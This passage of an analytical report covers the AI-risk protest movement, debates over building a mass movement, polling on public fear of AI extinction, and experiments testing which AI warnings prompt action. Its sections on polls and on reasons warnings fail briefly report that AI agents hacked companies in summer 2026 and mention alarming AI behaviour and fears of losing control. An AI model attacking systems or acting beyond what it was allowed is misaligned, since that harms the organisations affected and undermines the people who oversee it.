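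Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, compares his cause to the campaign against slavery. British abolitionists lobbied Parliament and also built popular support, although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. After founding their committee in 1787, the abolitionists needed 20 years to win a ban on the slave trade and about three more decades to end slavery itself. Many AI-risk campaigners expect to have much less time.

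In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht set out the opposing case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He accepts that public support helps, and credits it with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws. But he objects to campaigners trying to build a movement themselves, which he thinks would probably do more harm than good.

### Would the demands go out of date?

Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, and that the answer changes with the technology, depending, for example, on how close behind Chinese companies are and how much computing power goes to training models rather than running them. A movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4 would soon have been asking for something unworkable. Experts can change their advice quickly, but members of a popular movement tend to see a new demand as a betrayal. The measures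 experts agree on, such as transparency rules, are too dull to draw people to protests.

He adds that a movement could not tell whether it was winning, because nobody can measure a reduction in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, and can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose.

Da Rui and Fournes reply that PauseAI is really building a constituency that cares about catastrophic risk and would help any serious safety policy. They say the demand for a pause unites that constituency.

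So far the demand has held up better than Leicht expected. Stop the AI Race did not have to change it as new models appeared, because a promise to pause if everyone else does contains no technical threshold. Experts' proposals can become outdated. The laws that campaigners won in California and New York specify a fixed amount of computing power, which may soon be the wrong amount. But Leicht was probably right that success would be hard to measure. In September 2026, marchers had no good way to tell whether the company heads' new enthusiasm for a slowdown was a victory or just publicity.

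### Would other causes take over?

A movement large enough to matter would have to attract people worried about jobs, the environment or big business. Leicht thinks those worries have more popular appeal and would soon displace concern about catastrophic risk. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that had little to do with extinction.

The London march of February 2026 already had this mixture. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, welcomed the mixture, telling the crowd that people with many different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise likes AI describes mixed feelings about the march. The marcher takes job losses and deepfakes seriously but dismisses complaints about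 water use.

By December, some of the protests focused even less on extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. It invites people to march in climate, anti-racist or trade-union blocs, among others.

AI-risk campaigners have also influenced groups with other causes. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. They joined a call to freeze AI development, which is much closer to PauseAI's position than to an ordinary demand about jobs or water. The walkout's page also quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans. PauseAI still demanded a moratorium at its own rally in November, so other causes have joined the protests without taking over PauseAI.

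McCoy thinks campaigners must broaden their message, because talk of extinction will not "get hundreds of people to show up to a protest". The turnout in San Francisco in July and at PauseAI's rally in November suggests that talk of extinction can draw hundreds, at least once AI is in the news. Irreplaceable's walkout in San Francisco, which had a broader message, drew only about two dozen people, but it was on a Tuesday and the larger marches were on Saturdays. McCoy's view may apply better to the local campaigns against data centres.

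Rogers draws a different lesson from the climate movement, whose groups disagree about tactics but share the goal of limiting global warming. She wonders whether AI groups could ever agree on a similar goal, and suggests they meet regularly to look for one. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says his group accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they support a pause. He also wants to keep the message acceptable to both major US parties, and to avoid "at all costs" AI becoming a partisan issue as climate change did.

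A broad alliance can help stop a bill and still be poor at writing one. Leicht's later essay *The Flood* describes the coalition against the ban on state AI laws as "almost impossibly broad" and hard to redirect, with little agreement on policy. He would prefer separate groups that each speak for one constituency on one issue, such as artists on copyright. His model is the youth group Encode, which has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

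### Would the support look manufactured?

Leicht thinks politicians care less about the votes of 5,000 protesters than about the wider public mood the protest seems to reveal. If donors recruited the protesters, the protest reveals very little about that mood, and he fears that officials would then dismiss genuine public concern as well.

*Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) makes this accusation about protests in San Francisco, near Seattle and in Poland. Opponents had said much the same about AI-risk experts in 2023, when hardly anyone was marching, so avoiding street protests would not have protected campaigners from the accusation.

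It is also a weak charge against PauseAI. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports no confirmed funding beyond mid-2026. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI in the United States, complains in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy refused in 2023 to consider advocacy for a pause. She also says that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss the idea. Leicht's warning would apply more strongly if large donors began paying for street protests, which he advises against.

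### Would experts lose their credibility?

Few people know much about AI safety, so Leicht expects the most visible protesters to shape what the public thinks of it. Opponents would then use the protesters' worst moments against researchers and policy groups. He accepts the evidence that radicals can help moderates, but doubts that it applies when people cannot tell the two apart and the same donors fund both.

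The lockdown at OpenAI, the disorder inside Stop AI and the attack on Altman's house severely tested experts' standing the following year, but they seem to have kept it. In September 2026 ministers and company heads took warnings of catastrophe more seriously than before. In November the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the dangers of Anthropic's work, which more than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. What Leicht feared has not yet happened, but he could still be right that the risk was real, because the alarming behaviour of AI systems may have made up for damage that the protests did.

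Leicht acknowledged to Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and said he has no solution. Rogers thinks the insiders underestimate the public, and says some are "very rude and dismissive" about involving it.

### The disagreements of November 2026

By November 2026 campaigners were also arguing about what to ask of AI companies, especially Anthropic. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a choice between persuading developers to stop and keeping the most responsible ones ahead.

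In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that campaigners should first seek a global pause, for which raising public awareness is useful. They should also prepare a fallback in which the most careful companies pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts, and spend the time on safety research. Alexander objects to people who say that these companies must stop now, whatever their rivals do, and that employees should resign. He thinks this would wreck the fallback and barely improve the chances of a global pause.

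Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little. Grace also rejects the idea that the public is a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners should be afraid to wake. If Grace is right, Leicht's objections are much weaker, because even a clumsy law would be an improvement if it slowed AI down.

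Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reports that protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November as the company sold shares to the public for the first time. If Alexander is right, a protest that stopped only Anthropic could make matters worse by giving the lead to a less careful company. PauseAI's moratorium and Stop the AI Race's conditional promise avoid this problem because they would bind every company at once. The objection also depends on Anthropic having a useful lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for safety research, so little would be lost if a protest ended it.

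## What polls show about public fear of AI

Campaigners who disagree about building a mass movement also disagree about what the public already thinks. PauseAI's leaders believe that many people worry about AI catastrophe but keep quiet about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people avoid thinking about extinction and dismiss warnings of it. Polls give some support to both views, because people can think a catastrophe is possible and worry about it without thinking it likely, and still care more about the price of food.

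### Four things a poll can measure

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured worry about AI in September, after weeks of news about AI agents hacking companies. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in late May and early June, on how likely extinction is and which issues mattered most to them. YouGov (2023) asked Americans about extinction in April 2023 and has repeated the question since. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked in 2023 whether AI could become an extinction threat. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll on the size of the risk.

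| What the question measures | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? (AI Policy Institute, 2023) | 76 per cent said yes |
| Likelihood | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? (The Express Tribune, September 2026) | About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk |
| Likelihood | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? (The Argument, May–June 2026) | 27 per cent said it was likely |
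| Worry | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned |
| Worry | How concerned are you, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? (YouGov, April 2023) | 46 per cent were somewhat or very concerned |
| Priority | Which two issues matter most to you? (The Argument, May–June 2026) | 6 per cent named AI |

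Only the questions in quotation marks give the pollsters' own words.

A sensible person could give all of these answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would call it unlikely but might still be very concerned, as most patients would be about an operation that kills one in 20. They might also leave AI out of their top two issues because they expect the danger to come decades from now, or because they can't see what a politician would do about it.

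The claim that the public rejects warnings of catastrophe is therefore closest to the truth if it means that few people treat catastrophe as a priority. It is less accurate if it means that most people don't expect one, and wrong if it means that most people find the idea absurd.

### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac finds much more worry about AI than YouGov does. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern about extinction at 61 per cent among liberals and 44 per cent among conservatives. Unless moderates were more worried than liberals, the national figure was no higher than 61 per cent, at least 12 points below Quinnipiac's. The wording may explain some of the gap, since it is easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, Quinnipiac's phrase, than that it "will cause" the end of the human race,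 YouGov's. The samples may also contribute, because Quinnipiac rings random telephone numbers and YouGov questions people who signed up for an online panel.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous in both questions, because some people will answer based on how likely the event is and others based on how bad it would be. In 2023 YouGov found that 62 per cent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29 per cent of people aged 65 or over. The two groups differed less on how likely they thought it was.

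General unease may explain some of the answers. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how concerned people were about AI, without mentioning survival, and 38 per cent were very concerned. In September the same share were very concerned about human survival. YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41 per cent were concerned, though many of them may have been thinking of AI.

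Not everyone who fears for human survival shares AI-risk campaigners' main fear, which is losing control of AI systems. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents harming it on their own.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results, and a middle answer seems to attract optimists more than pessimists. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, all with random samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, though the positive share varied widely. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, while 52 per cent said they were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited. Gallup's positive share was also 9 per cent. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do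 more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34 per cent chose good and 55 per cent harm. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked about AI's effect on the country over ten years, and found that 17 per cent expected a positive effect, 42 per cent a negative one, and about a third good and bad in equal measure.

Some polls outside Roser's five had different results. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found slightly more people excited (36 per cent) than concerned (33 per cent). Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because careless or joking respondents can badly distort the results. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3 per cent.

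Support for a policy can also depend on how the pollster introduces it. After the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked about a six-month pause in several ways. The original version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Between 58 and 61 per cent supported a pause, depending on the version. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used more neutral wording and found 51 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against and 20 per cent neutral. Support was up to ten points lower with this wording, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

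### Did concern about losing control collapse?

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, write that public concern about losing control of AI is "holding steady" at around 60 per cent, and they list Seismic's own survey among their evidence. Critics of extinction warnings have attributed a conflicting finding to Seismic, that this concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. If true, that would suggest that years of warnings had failed or even backfired.

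Seismic, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey cannot measure a fall over two years, so at least one of the two numbers must come from another source. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release that announced the results, doesn't mention a fall. Its main message was that concern about AI was about to become mainstream.

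The 60 per cent figure is better supported, but it doesn't establish a trend either. Trippenbach and colleagues took it from "various polls" and acknowledge that some other polls show declining concern about AI harms. Pollsters who ask different questions can get similar results in different years even if opinion has changed.

The best way to track public fear of AI is to repeat the same question. YouGov found that 46 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction in April 2023, and 43 per cent that November. The figure was 39 per cent in YouGov's 2024 survey on feelings about AI, and 36 per cent in a survey that ended in early December 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It then rose again, with YouGov (2025) reporting an increase since March of that year. By September 2026, concern among liberals was 19 points higher than in 2023, while concern among conservatives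 had hardly changed.

Concern about extinction fell by ten points in about 20 months and then rose again. The decline was real but much smaller than a halving. These answers are not fully conclusive, because people can fear losing control of AI without expecting everyone to die.

The 36 per cent in YouGov's late 2024 survey matches the lower number in the disputed claim. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have compared YouGov's figure with a higher one from a different question. In 2023, for example, 54 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would threaten humanity rather than help it, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Comparing that with YouGov's 36 per cent would suggest an 18-point fall that neither pollster measured. The claim of a fall from 67 to 36 per cent is not worth relying on unless someone produces both original questions.

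### Opinion in other countries

Seismic's results from the five countries look much like American opinion. About a third of people said AI made them hopeful about the future, a third were fearful, and the rest were in between. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Slightly more of them worried about AI replacing human relationships (60 per cent) than about mass unemployment (57 per cent).

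People outside Europe and North America are more favourable towards AI. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trust AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. It also reports that 51 per cent of people worldwide had confidence in AI that does one task, such as translation, but that confidence fell when people heard terms like "superintelligence".

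Using AI doesn't seem to make people less fearful either. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. These countries also differ from others in many other ways, so the study doesn't show that using AI causes fear. Hope and fear can also grow together. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the share who felt nervous about them rose to 52 per cent.

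### What campaigners and companies ask

Campaigners tend to ask whether people agree with a warning or support a safeguard, often without mentioning the safeguard's possible drawbacks. ControlAI's YouGov poll, for example, asked about proving systems safe before release. The AI Policy Institute took the wording of a question from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and found that 70 per cent of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, so these results probably overstate how firmly they hold such views.

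The overstatement may be small, at least for safety rules. Quinnipiac, which wasn't campaigning for anything, asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 per cent were in favour and 9 per cent opposed. But a slowdown is a vague drawback, and people might answer differently if asked about higher prices or losing a lead to China.

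Companies have a reason to ask about benefits as well as dangers, because questions about hopes give them some good news to publish, which campaigners don't get if they ask only about safeguards. Anthropic asked members of the public about both their hopes and their fears, according to the website TokenFeed. The most popular hope was curing diseases such as cancer, at 48 per cent. The most common fear was job loss, at 64 per cent, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself. The poll didn't hide people's worries, and one poll can't establish how the whole industry behaves.

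### The case that the concern is shallow

In The Argument's survey, a quarter of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the well-known warnings about AI risk in 2023.

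Extinction also does poorly when people compare it with other dangers. Rethink Priorities found AI well behind nuclear weapons and climate change as a catastrophic risk, though not a wholly niche worry. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, had Americans rate 16 possible concerns about AI one at a time. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out on top. (Experiments on which messages move people to act ask a different question, since people may not act on what worries them most.)

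On this view, the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll are mostly people who had not thought much about AI and human survival until a pollster asked. They gave a reasonable answer, then returned to everyday concerns such as their bills.

### The case that the concern is serious

Public opinion about AI has been too consistent across polls to be explained by the questions alone. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026), published in June, reports that 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Alarming news about AI agents during the summer between the two surveys seems to have made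 little difference. Over a longer period, concern has grown relative to excitement. In 2021 about two Americans were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, although Pew had changed its wording slightly.

Many people also want AI development slowed or paused. When Quinnipiac offered four options for AI companies, 47 per cent of respondents chose to slow down and 30 per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which is close to PauseAI's demand. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban goes well beyond what most people want.

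Better-informed people don't seem to be less worried. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents, though people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

Polls also suggest that AI is becoming a higher priority for the public. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll by the research firm Public First in at least 15 countries, in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry among people's anxieties. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents could call any number of aims important, and about as many gave this rating to protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half gave it to competing with China.

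There is good evidence that concern about AI in general crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that concern about extinction does. Pew found 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans more concerned than excited, and Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of party in 2025. On extinction, the gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls has grown from three points in 2023 to 17. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats consider AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Campaigners who hope to keep extinction out of party politics may have little time left.

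### How many people care enough to matter?

Poll results on what people believe better support the view that public fear of AI is serious, while results on what they treat as urgent better support the view that it is shallow. Public First's ranking shows that AI can rank high among people's anxieties, but AI came last in a poll of what had driven Americans' votes that November.

For a committed minority, the averages matter less than the number of people who both expect a catastrophe and give AI priority. A rough estimate from The Argument's figures is 2 per cent of voters, since 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 25 per cent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That is about 60 people in the sample, and rounding alone could put the share anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent. In a race with 100,000 voters, like the hypothetical one described earlier, 2 per cent would be 2,000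 people, but only those who support the leading candidate and would cross party lines could threaten that candidate.

Judging by the same figures, only about a third of the voters who gave AI priority expected extinction, not much more than the 27 per cent among all voters. Most of them presumably had other reasons, such as jobs or children, so a candidate can't assume that a voter who is passionate about AI is worried about extinction.

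## Experiments on which AI warnings move people to act

Two experiments have compared how far different AI warnings move people to act, and the warning about human extinction came last in both. Other studies have found that extinction warnings do change people's minds. Almost all of this research measured the average response to a short text or a single event, but a committed minority grows from the few people who respond very strongly.

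### Choosing between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

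This method produces a clear ranking because people have to choose between messages and can't rate them all equally. A message picked as best and as worst equally often scores zero. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's summary slightly overstates this last result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". It was last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

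Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that without it the theme would have scored about zero instead of below zero. A better extinction message might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its framing.

A ranking also can't show how strong each message is, because people have to put all four in order whether they would act on all of them or none. And people may be wrong about what would move them to act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

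All four researchers work for organisations with an interest in the result. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look weak. But they also argue for campaigning on everyday harms, and the result suits that strategy.

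### A trial with a real petition

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, describes a trial dated March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, and by the end more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

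The post gives no formula for the index, so the scores are easy to misread. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the lab planned to measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, so the index may mix the two. The top score of exactly 100 also suggests that the lab gave the most effective text 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, readers would need to know what a score of zero represents to interpret a score of 14.

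Suppose that the index reflects only signatures, and that 26 per cent of the people who read about these four harms signed. If zero means that nobody signed, about 50 per cent signed after reading about the environment and 7 per cent after reading about extinction. But zero could represent the share who would sign without reading about any harm. If that share was 22 per cent, the results might have been 30 per cent for the environment and 23 per cent for extinction. Extinction would be a very poor theme for a petition if the gap were 43 points, but a gap of 7 points might matter little.

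Chance could also explain a small gap. The proposal described eight conditions. If the lab kept to that number, each condition had about 430 people, and two groups of that size can easily differ by five or six points by chance.

According to the LessWrong post, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people acted. People also responded more to harms that were already happening, and to harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. These findings are partly correlational, and people who are already politically active may be quicker to anger. Anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the week when coverage of fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok peaked, so a trial a month earlier or later might have produced a different ranking of the warnings.

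The harm that frightens people most may differ from the one they act on. Transformer reports that research by the same lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat, while the environment ranked first for willingness to act.

The lab has ties to campaigners. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and it planned to advise at least two AI advocacy groups on their messages. It published its analysis plan in advance, which makes the result harder to steer, but an independent test of the environmental message would still be useful.

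In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one or nothing. The negative text, which compared AI's energy use to that of whole countries, lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies rose by only 5 points on a similar scale. Environmental warnings may therefore change what people think of AI much more than what they want the government to do, although support for such rules was already fairly high.

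Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a news outlet, and this made almost no difference. The finding is discouraging for AI-risk campaigners, who have relied heavily on famous scientists. But the scientist in the experiment was unnamed and wrote about electricity, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to a Nobel laureate who warns about his own field.

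### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics of the AI-risk network in Washington objected that its focus on catastrophe would distract Congress from AI's present harms, and many fear the same effect on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect on the public in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people.

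The participants lived in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, some read about present problems such as discrimination, and others read about AI's benefits. The headlines about a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi, one of the two political scientists who did the research, says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

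This is good evidence that people can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about politics, because survey respondents can say they are very concerned about every issue, while newspapers and legislatures have to choose which issues to focus on. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Still, campaigners on jobs or deepfakes have little reason to fear that extinction warnings will make the public care less about those issues.

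Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, so their results don't reveal whether anyone did anything about it.

### Longer warnings: articles and a book talk

Most people who devote themselves to preventing an AI catastrophe have read or heard much more than a headline. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a longer warning in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' views, and found that it makes little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's views within one session, they also gave 100 American participants excerpts from three alarming articles, one of which compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons.

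The researchers analysed the answers of the 97 participants who passed a reading test. These participants' views on questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI shifted substantially. The excerpts covered other large harms to society as well as catastrophe, so the warnings about extinction may not explain the whole shift. Participants also answered within minutes of reading, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

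*Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier test in which people in the United States and the Netherlands answered surveys before and after seeing items from the mass media. Their awareness of existential risk from AI rose. Women and people with a bachelor's degree were more receptive than others.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an evening event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed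 surveys before and after the event.

The survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because people chose from a few broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

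Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but a sample of ten is too small to give that explanation much support.

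The audience was not representative of the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with a title about everyone dying, and they put the risk at 50 per cent before it began. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, the median AI researcher put it at 5 per cent, though that question, unlike this one, didn't ask people to assume that companies would be unimpeded. There was no comparison group, and the main speaker, a committed campaigner, helped write up the results.

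Self-selection matters less if the aim is to find recruits, because a campaign would also recruit from people who choose to attend. But the survey ended with the event, and nobody reports how many of the 180 later joined a group, gave money or wrote to a politician. Those figures would have been more informative than another question about probabilities.

### Why extinction warnings might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the weak public response to extinction warnings. They acknowledge that these come from research on other subjects and that no experiment has directly tested whether they apply to AI.

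The best-known reason warnings might fail is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. If so, extinction warnings should leave people no more worried. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more worried, and none of the Harvard newcomers lowered their estimate. People might accept a warning and then avoid acting on it, which would fit the theory, but these studies didn't test that.

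The ranking of the 18 messages doesn't fit the theory well either. Weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did very well, even though focus group participants kept bringing up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

Another proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. An ability that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but someone who expects it to keep gaining only as much as it did in the first six months would predict elevenfold growth. Psychologists have found this error even among highly educated people, and it could make a warning about rapidly self-improving AI sound like science fiction.

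The error could explain why people don't believe the danger is near. It explains less well why many voters who expect AI to drive humanity extinct still don't treat it as a priority. The British finding that people act more on present harms is consistent with this explanation, but people may care less about distant harms even if they understand growth well.

The remaining reason is that extinction by AI is unconnected to anyone's own experience. This explanation has the most support, since messages about jobs and children did best in the American test. But concern for oneself can't be the whole explanation. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking survey in which 55 per cent of Americans were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 per cent worried more about themselves than about society. Environmental harm also beat job loss in the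 British trial. It may matter more that a harm is familiar than that it threatens people personally.

The television film *The Day After* helped mobilise Americans against nuclear weapons in 1983, although nuclear war also threatens everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this exception to familiarity, arguing that viewers already knew pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but people can usually find something familiar in a message after it has succeeded, so the theory needs to be tested on predictions made in advance.

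All of these tests took place before the summer of 2026, when AI agents' attacks on companies were widely reported. If extinction warnings did poorly because the threat was unfamiliar, they should do better now, at least when they mention those attacks. A simple way to check would be to repeat the test of 18 messages.

The LessWrong post gives a different version of the last reason. It argues that people respond to stories with a victim to rescue and a part for themselves to play, and that extinction leaves them feeling powerless because it offers neither. Trippenbach and colleagues don't make this argument, but it is worth testing because campaigners could act on it by pairing the warning with a practical step for people to take. One British parliamentarian interrupted ControlAI's briefing to ask for such a step.

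Research on climate change gives the idea some indirect support. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* describes a study of 418 people in Britain. Those who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, while those who felt dread were less likely to. The researchers measured the feelings people already had and did not use a message to provoke them, so this is only a correlation. But if a warning about jobs makes people afraid or angry, and a warning about extinction makes them feel dread, that could explain much of the difference in how they respond.

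### The average reader and the rare recruit

The tests so far suggest that extinction is a poor theme for getting signatures from the general public. They don't show that it is a poor way to find activists. Suppose that a campaign shows a message about jobs to 1,000 people and a message about extinction to another 1,000, with these invented results:

| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
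| People who sign a petition | 80 | 30 |
| People who become regular volunteers | 1 | 5 |
| Total signatures if each volunteer collects 20 more | 100 | 130 |

The jobs message would come far ahead in an experiment that counted signatures, and it would be the right choice for a campaign that needed names by the end of the week. But a group that needed people to run local branches or brief legislators for years would do better with the extinction message. It would also end up with more signatures if each volunteer collected at least 13.

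Averages can hide such people. If 5 per cent of American adults, about 13 million people, always picked the extinction message as the most compelling of the four and everyone else always picked it as the least, it would come last by a wide margin. Trippenbach and colleagues could look for such a group in their existing data by counting how many people chose extinction messages as the most compelling nearly every time.

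Small experiments also can't reliably measure how many regular volunteers a warning recruits, because so few people become one. If the British trial had about 430 people in each group, and the hypothetical rates were correct, the extinction text would have produced about two regular volunteers and the jobs text probably none. That difference is too small to show which text recruits more.

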